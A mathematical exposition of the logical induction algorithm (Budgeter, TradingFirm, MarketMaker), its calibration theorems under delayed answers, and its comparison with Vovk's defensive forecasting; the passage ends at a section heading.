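The logical induction criterion concerns infinitely many traders, while MarketMaker defends against only one. It isn't enough to add up everyone's orders, giving smaller weights to traders further down a list, and treat the sum as a single trader's orders, because one trader's losses can offset another's gains.

Suppose the first trader buys one share of $1+1=2$ every day and has weight 1/2, while the second sells two shares every day and has weight 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel at every price. If they are the only traders, MarketMaker could leave the price at 0.5 forever. The first trader would then exploit the market, gaining 0.5 a day once the deductive process has listed the sentence. The second would lose 1 a day, so their weighted profits would sum to zero.

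Budgeter prevents this by limiting losses. Given a trader and a whole number $b$, it produces a copy of the trader whose holdings are never worth less than $-b$ in any world not yet ruled out. Let $V_W$ be the value of the trader's earlier trades in the world $W$, so that $b + V_W$ is the money it has left in that world. Let $L_W(p)$ be the amount that today's orders would lose there at prices $p$. Budgeter multiplies all of today's orders by

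$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{\max\bigl(1,\ L_W(p)/(b+V_W)\bigr)},$$

where $W$ ranges over the remaining worlds. The factor is 1 if the trader can afford its orders in all of them. Otherwise the world with the worst shortfall determines the factor.

For example, suppose that $b = 1$ and that the trader's holdings are worth $-0.7$ in some remaining world, so it can lose another 0.3 there. The trader then orders three shares of $\psi$ at a price of 0.2. If $\psi$ is false in that world, the full order would lose 0.6. The factor is then $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, so the copy buys 1.5 shares and its holdings fall to $-1$ in that world.

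Budgeter also permanently stops the copy from trading if the original trader's holdings were worth $-b$ or less at the end of any earlier day, in some world that was possible on that day. In the example, the original trader's holdings would fall to $-1.3$, so the copy keeps its 1.5 shares and never trades again. Budgeter therefore reduces a copy's orders on at most one day before stopping it.

This two-stage design keeps the orders continuous in today's prices. Whether a copy has stopped depends only on earlier prices, which are already fixed. Today's prices enter only through the scaling factor, which varies continuously with them. If a rule cancelled today's orders as soon as today's prices made them too expensive, the orders would jump, and there might be no suitable prices for MarketMaker to find.

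The proof uses two properties of Budgeter. First, a copy's holdings are never worth less than $-b$ in any remaining world. This stays true after the copy stops, because the deductive process can only remove worlds. Second, if the original trader's holdings are always worth more than $-b$ in the remaining worlds, the copy makes the same trades.

### TradingFirm

TradingFirm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, TradingFirm runs the program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial gives for $n$. If the program hasn't produced a valid set of orders by then, the pair makes no trades that day. Every pair on the list therefore behaves as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears with some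 polynomial that gives it enough time.

Trader number $k$ joins the firm on day $k$, and TradingFirm ignores any orders it would have made before then. The firm runs a copy of each trader at every budget. If $B_n^{k,b}$ stands for the orders on day $n$ of trader $k$ with budget $b$, the firm's orders are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b}.$$

The second sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can still compute it. The formulas for a trader's orders limit how many shares it can have traded by day $n$, and therefore how much it can have lost. All copies with budgets above this limit on losses make the same trades, so the firm adds their weights together and treats them as one copy.

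A single budget could be too small, and no program can work out in general how large a budget a trader will need. For the trader who buys $1+1=2$ at 0.5 every day, suppose the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. The copy with a budget of 1 stops after two days with two shares and makes a profit of 1. The copies with budgets of 5 or more never stop, because their holdings never fall below $-4.50$, and their profits grow without limit.

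The budgets keep the losses of the trader who sells two shares a day from cancelling out the buyer's profits. If the price stayed at 0.5, one more of the seller's copies would stop trading each day. The buyer's copies with budgets of 5 or more have a combined weight of 1/32, so the firm would eventually be trying to buy nearly 1/32 of a share every day at any price. MarketMaker would then have to move the price towards 1.

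### How traders gain and lose influence

The weights of all copies of trader $k$ add up to $2^{-k}$. When the value of the trader's holdings first falls to $-1$ in some remaining world, the copy with budget 1 stops, which removes half of this weight. Each further dollar of possible losses halves the remaining weight again.

Suppose that the list begins with these three traders:

| Trader | Orders | Weight |
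|---|---|---|
| 1 | buys $0.7 - p$ shares of $\phi$ | 1/2 |
| 2 | buys $0.5 - p$ shares of $\phi$ | 1/4 |
| 3 | buys $1 - p - q$ shares of $\phi$ and of $\neg\phi$ | 1/8 |

On day 3, all three traders are in the firm. At the fixed point, trader 3 makes no trades and $p$ is the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.5, or about 0.633. The price of $\neg\phi$ is about 0.367. At these prices, the firm buys 1/30 of a share for trader 1 and sells 1/30 of a share for trader 2, so whatever one of them gains, the other loses.

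If trader 2 loses enough bets of this kind for its weight to halve, the fixed point moves from 0.633 to 0.66. If trader 1's weight halves instead, it moves to 0.6. Successful traders can also gain influence, because profits let them place larger orders without running out of money. In an early draft from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues explain intuitively that a logical inductor learns because foolish traders soon run out of money, and prices then depend more on the traders who have recognised real patterns.

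Proven sentences affect the prices through these budgets. When the deductive process lists a sentence, it rules out worlds, so traders who bet correctly have more money to spend in the worst remaining world. The shares of traders who bet wrongly no longer pay off in any remaining world. The algorithm works without information about what the sentences mean. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the deductive process could identify the basic sentences by number and output only facts such as "number 8517 is false", and the algorithm would still develop accurate probabilities for arithmetic.

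Budgeter treats money tied up in open questions the same as money a trader has lost. Suppose a trader spends 5 dollars on shares of sentences that the process has neither proved nor refuted, and all of them are false in some world that is still possible. The trader's copies with budgets of 5 dollars or less then stop trading for good, even if all the sentences later turn out to be true.

### Why no efficient trader exploits the market

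The full algorithm repeats two steps every day. On day $n$, TradingFirm produces the combined orders from the earlier prices, and MarketMaker finds prices at which those orders gain at most $2^{-n}$ in any world. Any sentence that doesn't appear in the orders gets a price of 0, so each day's price list contains only finitely many nonzero prices.

The proof that these prices satisfy the logical induction criterion is by contradiction:

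1. By MarketMaker's rule, the firm's total gain is always less than 1, in every world.
2. Suppose that an efficient trader exploits the market. It has some number $k$ on the firm's list. Ignoring its orders before day $k$ changes the value of its holdings by at most a fixed amount, so it would still exploit the market if it started on day $k$.
3. An exploiting trader's possible losses are limited, so some budget $b$ is large enough that the copy with this budget makes every trade unchanged. Let $V$ be the value of this copy's holdings on some day in some remaining world. The copy contributes $2^{-k-b}\,V$ to the value of the firm's holdings.
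4. The other copies can't cancel this contribution. A copy with budget $b'$ of trader $k'$ costs the firm at most $b'\,2^{-k'-b'}$. The sum $1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + \dots$ over all budgets is 2, and the weights $1/2 + 1/4 + \dots$ over all traders add up to 1. Altogether the other copies lose at most 2.

Combining these facts gives

$$2^{-k-b}\,V - 2 < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V < 3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

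But if the trader exploited the market, $V$ would have no upper limit, which is a contradiction. So no efficient trader exploits the market, which means the prices form a logical inductor.

The weights must shrink for step 4 to work. Each trader can lose only a limited amount, but if all the weights were equal, infinitely many traders could together lose enough to cancel any profit.

The last inequality limits the gains of traders far down the list only weakly. The copy of trader 1 with a budget of 1 can never be more than 12 ahead, but the limit is 98,304 for trader 10 with a budget of 5 and about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ for trader 100 with a budget of 1.

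### The draft's version of the proof

The August 2016 draft instead gives every trader a single budget of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues justify this by noting that any trader who exploits the market has a scaled-down version that also exploits it and never risks more than 1. A trader who comes close to the limit has its orders cut, but can trade again if its position improves.

The draft then scales trader $i$ down further, so that it can never lose more than $2^{-i}$ and its holdings are worth at most $2^{-i}$ when it joins the market on day $i$. The market maker never owes these scaled-down traders more than 2 in total. If one of them were worth 3 or more, the others would have to have lost at least 1 between them, but their combined losses are always less than 1. Each trader is therefore worth less than 3 on every day and in every remaining world.

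### Running time

The 2016 paper doesn't give a running time for the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the running time depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries the rational prices, and they don't specify either order.

Several parts of the algorithm are very slow. For example, MarketMaker's search uses no information about which prices are likely to work. If the orders involved ten sentences and MarketMaker tried only the prices 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 for each sentence, there would be about $10^{30}$ possible price lists.

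Budgeter has to find the worst remaining world for each copy of each trader. It can't pick the best or worst truth value for each sentence separately, as MarketMaker does, because the deductive process might have ruled out the resulting world. With 30 unrelated sentences there are about a billion combinations of truth values to check, and each further sentence doubles the number. Faster methods exist for many such problems, but no known method is fast for all of them.

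Useful traders may also join very late. If the list orders programs by length, about $2^{100}$ programs come before the typical program of 100 bits. A trader whose shortest program has that length would join the firm on around day $10^{30}$, and its weight would at first be far too small to visibly affect prices.

A faster algorithm could avoid some of this work, but Garrabrant and colleagues expect that, in general, the less time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices, the more days those prices will take to approach their limits. They leave the exact form of this tradeoff as an open problem. Even with a faster algorithm, no program could compute how long the price of each provable sentence will take to approach 1, as described earlier.

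For practical use, "Logical Induction" (2016) suggests restricting the method to a narrow subject, allowing only very simple traders, and replacing the exhaustive search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves the prices in small steps. Such a program would lose the general guarantee, and the paper leaves open the empirical question of whether it would still learn to respect logical patterns.

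## Calibration of a logical inductor when answers come late

A trader in a logical inductor's market may buy a sentence a million days before it is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several calibration theorems for logical inductors, and how strong each one is depends on what traders can learn about earlier answers before they bet again.

The theorems concern a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that an efficient program can write out. The axioms must prove or refute each sentence. Let $t_n$ be 1 if they prove $\phi_n$ and 0 if they refute it, and let $p_n$ be the market's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$. Day $n$ may come long before the deductive process lists the answer.

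A weighting gives each day a number $w_n$ between 0 and 1, and plays the part of a test function. The weights must add up to infinity, and an efficient program must be able to write each $w_n$ as a continuous formula in the prices up to day $n$, like a trader's order. The weighted bias is

$$B_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,(p_i - t_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

$B_n$ is positive when prices have been too high. If every weight is 1, it is the average price minus the fraction of sentences that are true.

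### An average that keeps returning to zero

Suppose that a market prices one sentence a day, and that the sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on. All the sentences in a batch have the same truth value, which the deductive process reveals just after the market has priced the last of them. The truth values of the batches look like tosses of a fair coin, so the market always says 0.5. Here is one way the first six batches could turn out:

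| Batch | Sentences | Truth value | $B_n$ at the end of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | −0.500 |
| 2 | 10 | false | 0.409 |
| 3 | 100 | true | −0.410 |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 0.409 |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 0.491 |
| 6 | 100,000 | true | −0.401 |

Each batch is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so the latest batch dominates the average. The average crosses zero as it moves from one extreme to the other, on days 2, 20, 202 and 22,020. It will cross zero again whenever two successive batches have different truth values.

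Zero is therefore a limit point of the averages, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. They don't converge to zero, which would require them to stay close from some day on. Someone who checked the record at the end of a batch would find very poor calibration, even though 0.5 was the best available price every day.

The example simplifies one by Garrabrant and colleagues, in which each batch depends on whether a very late digit of $\pi$ is even. They considered correcting for the correlation by checking the price of each sentence conditional on the answers to the earlier ones. But the $n-1$ earlier sentences have $2^{n-1}$ possible combinations of answers, and small errors in that many conditional prices would leave the price of $\phi_n$ almost unconstrained.

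### Four theorems

For any logical inductor and any sequence of sentences as above:

1. Recurring unbiasedness: for every weighting, zero is a limit point of $B_n$. If $B_n$ converges, it converges to zero.
2. Recurring calibration, also called simple calibration: choose rational numbers $a < b$ and let the weight be 0 when the price is outside the interval from $a$ to $b$, rising continuously to 1 inside it. An efficient program must supply the widths of the rising parts, which are positive rational numbers. If the weights add up to infinity, the weighted fraction of true sentences has a limit point in the interval, endpoints included. If the fraction converges, its limit is in the interval.
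3. Unbiasedness from feedback: suppose that the weights are zero except on days $f(1) < f(2) < \dots$, where $f(k) > k$ and a program can compute $f(k)$ in time polynomial in $f(k)$. Suppose also that a program can find out whether $\phi_{f(k)}$ is true in time at most proportional to $f(k+1)$. Then $B_n$ converges to zero.
4. Learning pseudorandom frequencies: suppose that the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to the same number $p$ for every weighting. Then the price $p_n$ converges to $p$.

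The first two theorems guarantee only a limit point unless the average converges. The third guarantees that the average error converges, and the fourth that the prices themselves converge.

Recurring calibration follows from recurring unbiasedness. If all the prices that count are between $a$ and $b$, so is their average, and the fraction of true sentences keeps returning to that average. Recurring unbiasedness is also harder to satisfy by cheating. A reasoner whose "80 percent" sentences come true too rarely could improve its calibration by assigning 80 percent to some sentences it knows to be true. If an efficient program can pick out those sentences, a weighting that covers only them will reveal the bias.

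### Betting before the last answer arrives

The strong-law betting strategy stakes a fixed fraction of current capital in each round. A trader can't do this within a batch, because its earlier bets haven't been settled yet. Suppose it has 1 dollar and buys 0.1 shares of each sentence at 0.5. After 20 sentences it has spent the dollar, and in one of the remaining worlds every share is worthless. It would put 5,000 dollars at risk over the sixth batch. Exploitation requires limited losses, so the trader has to spread a limited sum over the whole batch, however long it is.

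For such a trader, the sixth batch counts no more than the second, although it counts 10,000 times as much in $B_n$. If the trader spends a tenth of its capital on each batch, it gains a tenth when the batch is true and loses a tenth when it is false. Over the six batches its capital goes from 1 to 1.10, 0.99, 1.09, 0.98, 0.88 and 0.97, so it makes no profit even though the average was repeatedly wrong by more than 0.4.

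Long batches limit how much a trader can gain, even when the market is making a real mistake. Suppose a trader knows that every sentence in the sixth batch is true. If it spends all its money buying them at 0.5, it doubles its money when the answer arrives. The market can therefore misprice all 100,000 sentences, and the trader will double its money only once.

A persistent bias is easier to exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove recurring unbiasedness. Suppose that on every day, past and future, the average price so far has been too low by more than 0.2. A trader who starts on day 9 buys 0.01 shares a day until it owns one full share, on day 108. By then the truth values exceed the prices by more than $0.2 \times 108 = 21.6$ in total. The first eight days can account for at most 8 of this, so the trader's purchases will eventually earn more than $0.01 \times 13.6$, or about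 0.14. Other traders do the same from later starting days, with smaller daily purchases. Each is sure to earn at least 0.1 on a single share, and a logical inductor's prices can't allow such returns forever.

The trader stops on day 108 because it has used up its budget. That is a good day to stop only because the average is too low every day. If the average swings, as in the table, the trader may stop at an unfavorable point in the swing, and it can't use the answers to choose a better day because they haven't arrived.

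### The trader behind unbiasedness from feedback

When answers arrive between bets, a trader can profit even from a bias that comes and goes. Let $K$ be its capital. On day $f(k)$ it buys $\varepsilon w K$ shares of that day's sentence, where $w$ is the day's weight, and on day $f(k+1)$ it sells them and makes its next purchase. By then an efficient program can compute the answer, even if the deductive process has not listed it, so the market price must be close to the correct value, 0 or 1, or another trader would exploit the difference. The trader therefore sells each share for almost exactly what it is worth.

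Each sentence multiplies the trader's capital by about $1 + \varepsilon w(t - p)$, as in the strong-law strategy. The same bound on logarithms gives

$$\ln K \ge \varepsilon W\,(-B - 2\varepsilon) - C,$$

where $W$ is the total weight so far, $B$ is the bias, and the constant $C$ covers the early days, when even the prices of easily computed answers may be wrong. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the bias is −0.3 when the total weight is 2,000, the capital is at least $e^{20-C}$.

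If the bias falls below $-3\varepsilon$ infinitely often, the right side is at least $\varepsilon^2 W - C$ each time. Since $W$ grows without limit, the trader's gains have no upper limit, even if the bias returns to zero in between. The trader also never loses more than its initial dollar, so it exploits the market. If prices are too high instead, a similar trader exploits the market by selling.

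In the batch example, if a program can compute each batch's answer in time for the next batch, this theorem applies to the weighting that counts only the first day of each batch after the first (days 2, 12, 112, 1,112 and so on). The average error on those days converges to zero, even though the average over all days does not converge.

### Comparing forecasters when delays grow

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) had already used the idea of counting only well-separated predictions. They study how to predict the results of large computations after seeing the results of smaller ones. In their main example, which also has growing batches, forecasters must predict the $k$th toss of a fair coin $10^{k-1}$ times before they see it.

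The best forecast is always 0.5, but regret doesn't identify it as the best. With the truth values in the table, the total squared loss of a gambler who always says 1 is 11,010 after five batches, and that of a forecaster who always says 0.5 is 2,778. After the sixth batch, the gambler's loss is still 11,010, but the forecaster's has risen to 27,778.

A second gambler always says 0. If a forecaster doesn't lean towards the right answer in a long batch, its total loss by the end of the batch exceeds one of the gamblers' by at least 15 percent of the largest possible total loss. With fair coins this happens infinitely often, so no forecaster's average regret can tend to zero against both gamblers. Giving later predictions less weight would solve the problem for these batches, but the same weights would fail if the $k$th coin appeared $10^{10^k}$ times.

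EvOp, an algorithm by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, compares forecasters in pairs. It waits for a prediction on which the two differ noticeably, ignores later predictions until the answer arrives, and then looks for the next disagreement. This keeps the gamblers from winning a whole batch with one lucky guess. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival, with a handicap for forecasters further down its list, and copies the one with the best score. If the answers on a subsequence always arrive eventually, and some forecaster makes the best possible predictions there given what anyone has observed, EvOp's loss on each of those predictions approaches that forecaster's.

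This is only a partial solution. If every available forecaster is imperfect, the theorem doesn't guarantee that EvOp will do as well as the best of them. EvOp also learns extremely slowly. In the coin example it gets at most one useful comparison per batch, so 20 comparisons take more than $10^{19}$ predictions. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation also need not add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes random outcomes, but the result of a computation is fixed. To adapt it to computations, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor needed a definition of a sequence that looks random to a reasoner with limited computing time, and they didn't know a satisfactory one. The fourth theorem above uses such a definition, which counts a sequence as pseudorandom if no weighting can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest.

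### The digits of π

In the best-known example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" tends to 10 percent if late digits of $\pi$ are hard to predict. Taken literally, this condition is false, because known methods compute the $n$th digit in time polynomial in $n$. A trader can therefore compute the digit on day $n$, so the price has to approach 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 when it is not.

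Their detailed version instead uses the digit in position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that $\mathrm{Ack}(3,3)$ is 61 and $\mathrm{Ack}(4,4)$ is far too large to write out. The sentence about the digit stays short because it uses the function's name. The assumption is now that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that this remains true under every weighting that an efficient program can produce from the market's prices. This assumption is plausible but unproven, and mathematicians haven't even shown that a tenth of all the digits of $\pi$ are 7s.

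Given the assumption, suppose the price falls below 0.08 infinitely often. A trader starts to buy when the price falls below 0.09 and buys at full strength below 0.08. It never holds more than one share whose answer is still open. Checking whether the deductive process has settled a sentence may be slow, so the trader limits the steps it spends on this each day and treats the sentence as open until the check succeeds.

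Every answer arrives eventually, so the trader can keep buying, and its total purchases grow without limit. The sizes of its purchases form a permitted weighting, so by assumption about a tenth of the shares it buys will pay out, and in the long run at least 9.5 percent will. It pays at most 0.09 per share, so it earns an average of at least 0.005 on each. Open bets reduce the value of its holdings by at most 1 in any remaining world, so after 10,000 shares it is at least 49 ahead, and its gains keep growing.

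A market with such prices is therefore not a logical inductor. A trader who sells can likewise exploit prices that stay a fixed margin above 10 percent or keep returning there, so the price on day $n$ tends to 0.1. The price of each sentence later moves to 0 or 1, once the market has had time to learn the digit.

The trader copes with the delay by buying rarely, which works because the assumption covers every weighting, including the sparse one formed by its own purchases. In the batch example the assumption fails, since the fraction of true sentences doesn't converge when every day counts equally. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem whose assumption covers only patient weightings. For a function $f$ like the one in the feedback theorem, a weighting is patient if its total weight between day $n$ and day $f(n)$ never exceeds some constant. If $f(n)$ comes after the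 answer to $\phi_n$, a patient weighting can give each batch only a limited total weight. If the batches look like fair coin tosses under every patient weighting, the prices converge to 0.5. The logical inductor's prices then end up close to those in the table, and its unweighted average error never stops oscillating.

### Late outcomes in the forecasting game

A fixed delay is much easier to handle. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) splits rounds of hypothesis testing into separate streams so that each answer arrives before the next test in its stream. If answers come three rounds late, four streams are enough, and every round is still used. When delays grow without limit, no fixed number of streams is enough.

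*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives a betting guarantee that holds when answers arrive in irregular batches, as long as the bettor fixes the stake before each batch and the delays are independent of the outcomes. The second condition often fails in mathematics. For example, running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it halts, but showing that a program never halts may take much longer.

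Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, allow outcomes to arrive after arbitrary delays. Their example is a doctor who forecasts whether patients have a disease and learns the answer only at a follow-up visit. In their method, a learning algorithm uses the outcomes seen so far to choose a test, and a second step finds a forecast, or a random choice among forecasts, at which that test can gain almost nothing. K29 is a special case of this method. Late outcomes affect only the learning algorithm, because the second step uses just the current test.

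For test functions built from a fixed list of bounded features, the total error after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T + d_1 + \dots + d_T},$$

where $d_t$ is the delay in round $t$, and a delay of 1 means that the outcome arrives before the next forecast. The average error tends to zero if the sum of the delays grows more slowly than $T^2$.

Calibration is therefore possible even when delays grow without limit. Suppose that batches have 1, 2, 3, ... rounds and that each batch's outcomes arrive at its end. After 1,000 batches there have been 500,500 rounds, and the bound, ignoring its constant factor, is about 0.026 per round and still shrinking. With the tenfold batches in the table, by contrast, the delays add up to about $0.41\,T^2$ by the end of the sixth batch. The bound is then 0.64 per round, and it stays near that value at the end of every later batch.

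## The two constructions compared

Suppose that on some day the traders in a logical inductor's market place orders for only one sentence. Let $S(p)$ be the total number of shares they buy at price $p$. MarketMaker then needs a fixed point of

$$F(p) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p + S(p))\bigr).$$

This is the map from the two-outcome version of defensive forecasting. The cutoffs have no effect at a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, so $S$ is zero there. The price 1 is a fixed point if $S(1) \ge 0$, and the price 0 is a fixed point if $S(0) \le 0$.

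Vovk and colleagues' rule always picks one of these prices. It picks a zero of $S$ if there is one, and otherwise 1 or 0. Any other forecast would let Skeptic gain. Skeptic gains $S(p)(1-p)$ if the event happens and $-S(p)\,p$ if it doesn't. When $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, one of these is positive unless $S(p) = 0$. At $p = 1$ Skeptic can gain only if $S(1)$ is negative, and at $p = 0$ only if $S(0)$ is positive. So when there is only one sentence to price, MarketMaker and the defensive forecaster have the same problem with the same solutions.

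With many sentences, the trader's gain is a sum with one term for each sentence. At a fixed point no term is positive, so the trader can't profit under any combination of truth values. Conversely, if the trader can't profit under any combination, the prices are a fixed point. Under the combination best for the trader, every share it buys pays off and every share it sells is worthless, so no term is negative. If the total is still at most zero, every term must be zero, which happens only at a fixed point.

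MarketMaker therefore works like a group of defensive forecasters, one for each sentence. They have to choose their prices together because the stake on one sentence can depend on the prices of all the others.

### Where the parts correspond

| Defensive forecasting | Logical induction | Where the match is inexact |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic's stake | A trader's orders | Orders can cover many sentences, and an efficient program must write them |
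| Mixture of tests | TradingFirm | Forecaster picks the tests; TradingFirm eventually includes every efficient trader |
| Capital that can't go below zero | Budgeter | Skeptic has one amount of capital; a trader has a different amount in each remaining world |
| Intermediate value theorem | Brouwer's theorem | Repeated halving finds a price for one event, but not for many sentences at once |
| Reality | Deductive process | Reality gives an answer in every round; the process may answer late or never |
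| Skeptic's capital stays bounded | No trader exploits the market | A trader's value has to stay bounded in every remaining world, even if no bet has paid out |

Budgeter does the same job as the ban on bankruptcy if the process has settled all earlier bets. The trader's budget plus its past gains is then a single number, which corresponds to Skeptic's capital. Suppose this number is 2 and the trader orders 8 tickets at 0.4. It could lose 3.2, so Budgeter multiplies the order by $2/3.2$ and the trader gets 5 tickets, the most that Skeptic could buy with the same capital. But Budgeter is stricter in that it then stops this copy of the trader for good, even if the bet wins, whereas a Skeptic who risks everything and wins can keep betting. Copies with larger budgets can continue.

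Mixing also works for the same reason in both constructions: no member of the mixture can lose enough to cancel out another member's profits. An account that starts with a share $w$ of the capital in Skeptic's mixture can't grow by more than a factor of $1/w$, since the total never exceeds 1. A copy of a trader with weight $w$ in TradingFirm always gains less than $3/w$.

The betting accounts used by Vovk and colleagues stake only a fraction of their current capital, so nothing else has to limit their losses. TradingFirm has to limit the losses of the programs it runs, because they are arbitrary and some make reckless bets.

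### Dawid's sequence as a sentence

In logical induction, a sentence's truth can depend on the forecast in the same way as the outcome chosen by Dawid's Reality, even though no opponent chooses the answers. A standard technique from Gödel's work on self-reference gives a sentence $\chi_n$ that is provably equivalent to "the market's price for $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 0.5". The market is a computer program, so its price on day $n$ is a mathematical fact, and the deductive process can eventually prove or disprove $\chi_n$ by running the program.

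A trader who buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise would gain at least 0.5 every day, as Skeptic does when Reality follows Dawid's strategy. No price can prevent this gain, but the market excludes the trader because its orders jump at 0.5, and orders must vary continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this condition to mean that "the trader has only finite-precision access to the market prices". Vovk and colleagues also appealed to finite precision when they defended continuous tests.

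This interpretation needs care because the precision isn't fixed. A trader's orders on day $n$ can go from buying a share to selling one over a price range of width $2^{-n}$, since a program needs only about $n$ digits to write this number. Traders can therefore detect smaller and smaller price differences as time goes on, though they can't reverse an order without passing through zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 0.5, a property they call paradox resistance. To see why, suppose the price falls below 0.4 infinitely often. A trader can buy gradually below 0.45, with at most one open share at a time, like the trader in the example of the digits of $\pi$. Whenever it buys, the price is below 0.5, so the sentence is true. Each share costs at most 0.45 and eventually pays 1, so the trader's gains grow without limit. If the price rises above 0.6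 infinitely often, a trader can exploit the market in the same way by selling.

The theorem holds for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the price tends to 0.8. The error is then about 0.2 when the price is just below the threshold and about −0.8 when the price is at or just above the threshold. For the errors to cancel, the price must be below the threshold about four times out of five, so the sentence is true about 80 percent of the time. In the forecasting game, where answers arrive immediately, the fraction of 1s converges to 0.8. A logical inductor guarantees only that the fraction keeps returning to 0.8, because the answers may not reach the traders for a long time.

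Apart from such borderline cases, a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show this for claims that today's price for some sentence is between $a$ and $b$. The market's price for such a claim tends to 1 on days when the claim is true by more than a small margin, and to 0 on days when it is false by more than a small margin. The margin may shrink to zero over time, but the theorem does not cover prices within it. The price of $\chi_n$ has to end up within this margin of 0.5. If it were clearly below 0.5, the market would give a price near 1 to the claim that it is below 0.5. That claim is $\chi_n$ itself, so its price would have to be both near 1 and below 0.5, which is impossible.

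Along with continuity, a limit on traders' computing time protects the market. A trader with enough time could compute the market's price for $\chi_n$ in advance, then buy or sell one share using a formula that doesn't include the price. This order is constant and therefore continuous, but the trader would win every day. Efficient traders don't have time for this computation. The forecasting game doesn't need to limit Skeptic's computing time, because Skeptic announces the stake before Forecaster chooses the price.

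Randomising the price wouldn't make it safe to allow orders that jump as the price changes. In Vovk's randomised version of defensive forecasting, Reality chooses the outcome before the random draw, but the truth of $\chi_n$ depends on the price drawn. If the market drew 0.49, the trader would buy a true sentence, and if it drew 0.51, the trader would sell a false one. The trader would gain 0.51 either way.

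### What logical induction adds

A logical inductor can learn how different questions are related, whereas separate defensive forecasters may each be calibrated and still contradict each other. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, and another gives dry weather a probability of 1 on dry days and 0 on rainy days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities add up to 1.5 on dry days and 0.5 on rainy days. If each forecaster trades a ticket that pays 1 when its event happens, at a price equal to its probability, a bettor can gain 0.5 a day by selling both tickets on dry days and buying both on rainy days.

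A defensive forecaster can avoid this by treating rain and dry weather as two outcomes of one event, but someone has to specify the outcomes in advance. In logical induction, traders can discover the relationship and profit from it. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and this can be proved from the axioms for each input separately, by running the program, but not for all inputs at once. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price on day $n$ of "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" tends to 1 as $n$ grows, even if the run takes far longer than $n$ days. The sum of the prices of the three separate outputs also tends to 1, although the prices may not indicate which output is correct.

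Logical induction also covers bets that never pay out, such as a bet that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Consistency means that no proof from the axioms leads to a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, they can't settle this question, so a trader who bets on it never learns the outcome. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the day-$n$ price of "no proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction" tends to 1 as $n$ grows. But the price of the claim that arithmetic is consistent approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

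Budgeter has to consider possible worlds because of open bets. If it valued shares at their current market prices instead, a trader could buy a share of a different false sentence at 0.5 every day and appear to have lost nothing as long as the prices stayed the same. If proofs that the sentences are false took longer and longer to arrive, the trader could build up any number of worthless shares before its apparent wealth ran out. Its losses could then offset the profits of better traders. Budgeter assumes the worst about every open bet, so it stops the trader before this happens.

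### Coherent prices every day

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm guarantees coherent prices only in the limit. Suppose a trader buys one share of $\phi$ and one of $\neg\phi$ whatever the prices are. The only fixed point has both prices at 1. The trader pays 2 for shares that will together be worth 1, so it can't profit, but the prices imply that both $\phi$ and $\neg\phi$ are certain. Other traders can profit by selling both shares, so they will eventually correct such prices.

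In the version of defensive forecasting based on Takemura's lemma, every forecast is a complete probability distribution. If the two outcomes are "$\phi$ is true" and "$\phi$ is false", their probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, so a trader who buys one share of each pays 1 for shares worth 1 in total and breaks even.

We can use the same lemma to make MarketMaker's prices coherent. We treat each combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders as one outcome, like sun, cloud or rain in a weather forecast, and leave out the combinations that the deductive process has already ruled out. A distribution $P$ over these outcomes gives each sentence a price, which is the total probability of the outcomes in which it is true. At these prices, the orders' expected gain under $P$ is zero. The lemma, as Vovk states it, therefore provides a $P$ at which the orders gain nothing in any of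 the outcomes.

Every world that remains on day $n$ also remained on all earlier days, so the firm's daily gains can't add up to a profit in that world. This is the only property of MarketMaker that the proof of the logical induction criterion uses. As before, the market can use rational approximations with a total allowance of less than 1. This gives a logical inductor whose prices satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, at least for the sentences in that day's orders.

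This makes the search harder, because ten unrelated sentences have ten prices but 1,024 combinations of truth values. The prices could also still be inconsistent with arithmetic. For example, until the deductive process rules out worlds in which the same digit of $\pi$ is both a 7 and an 8, the claim that it is a 7 and the claim that it is an 8 could each have a price of 0.6.

### A logical inductor on a sequence of bits

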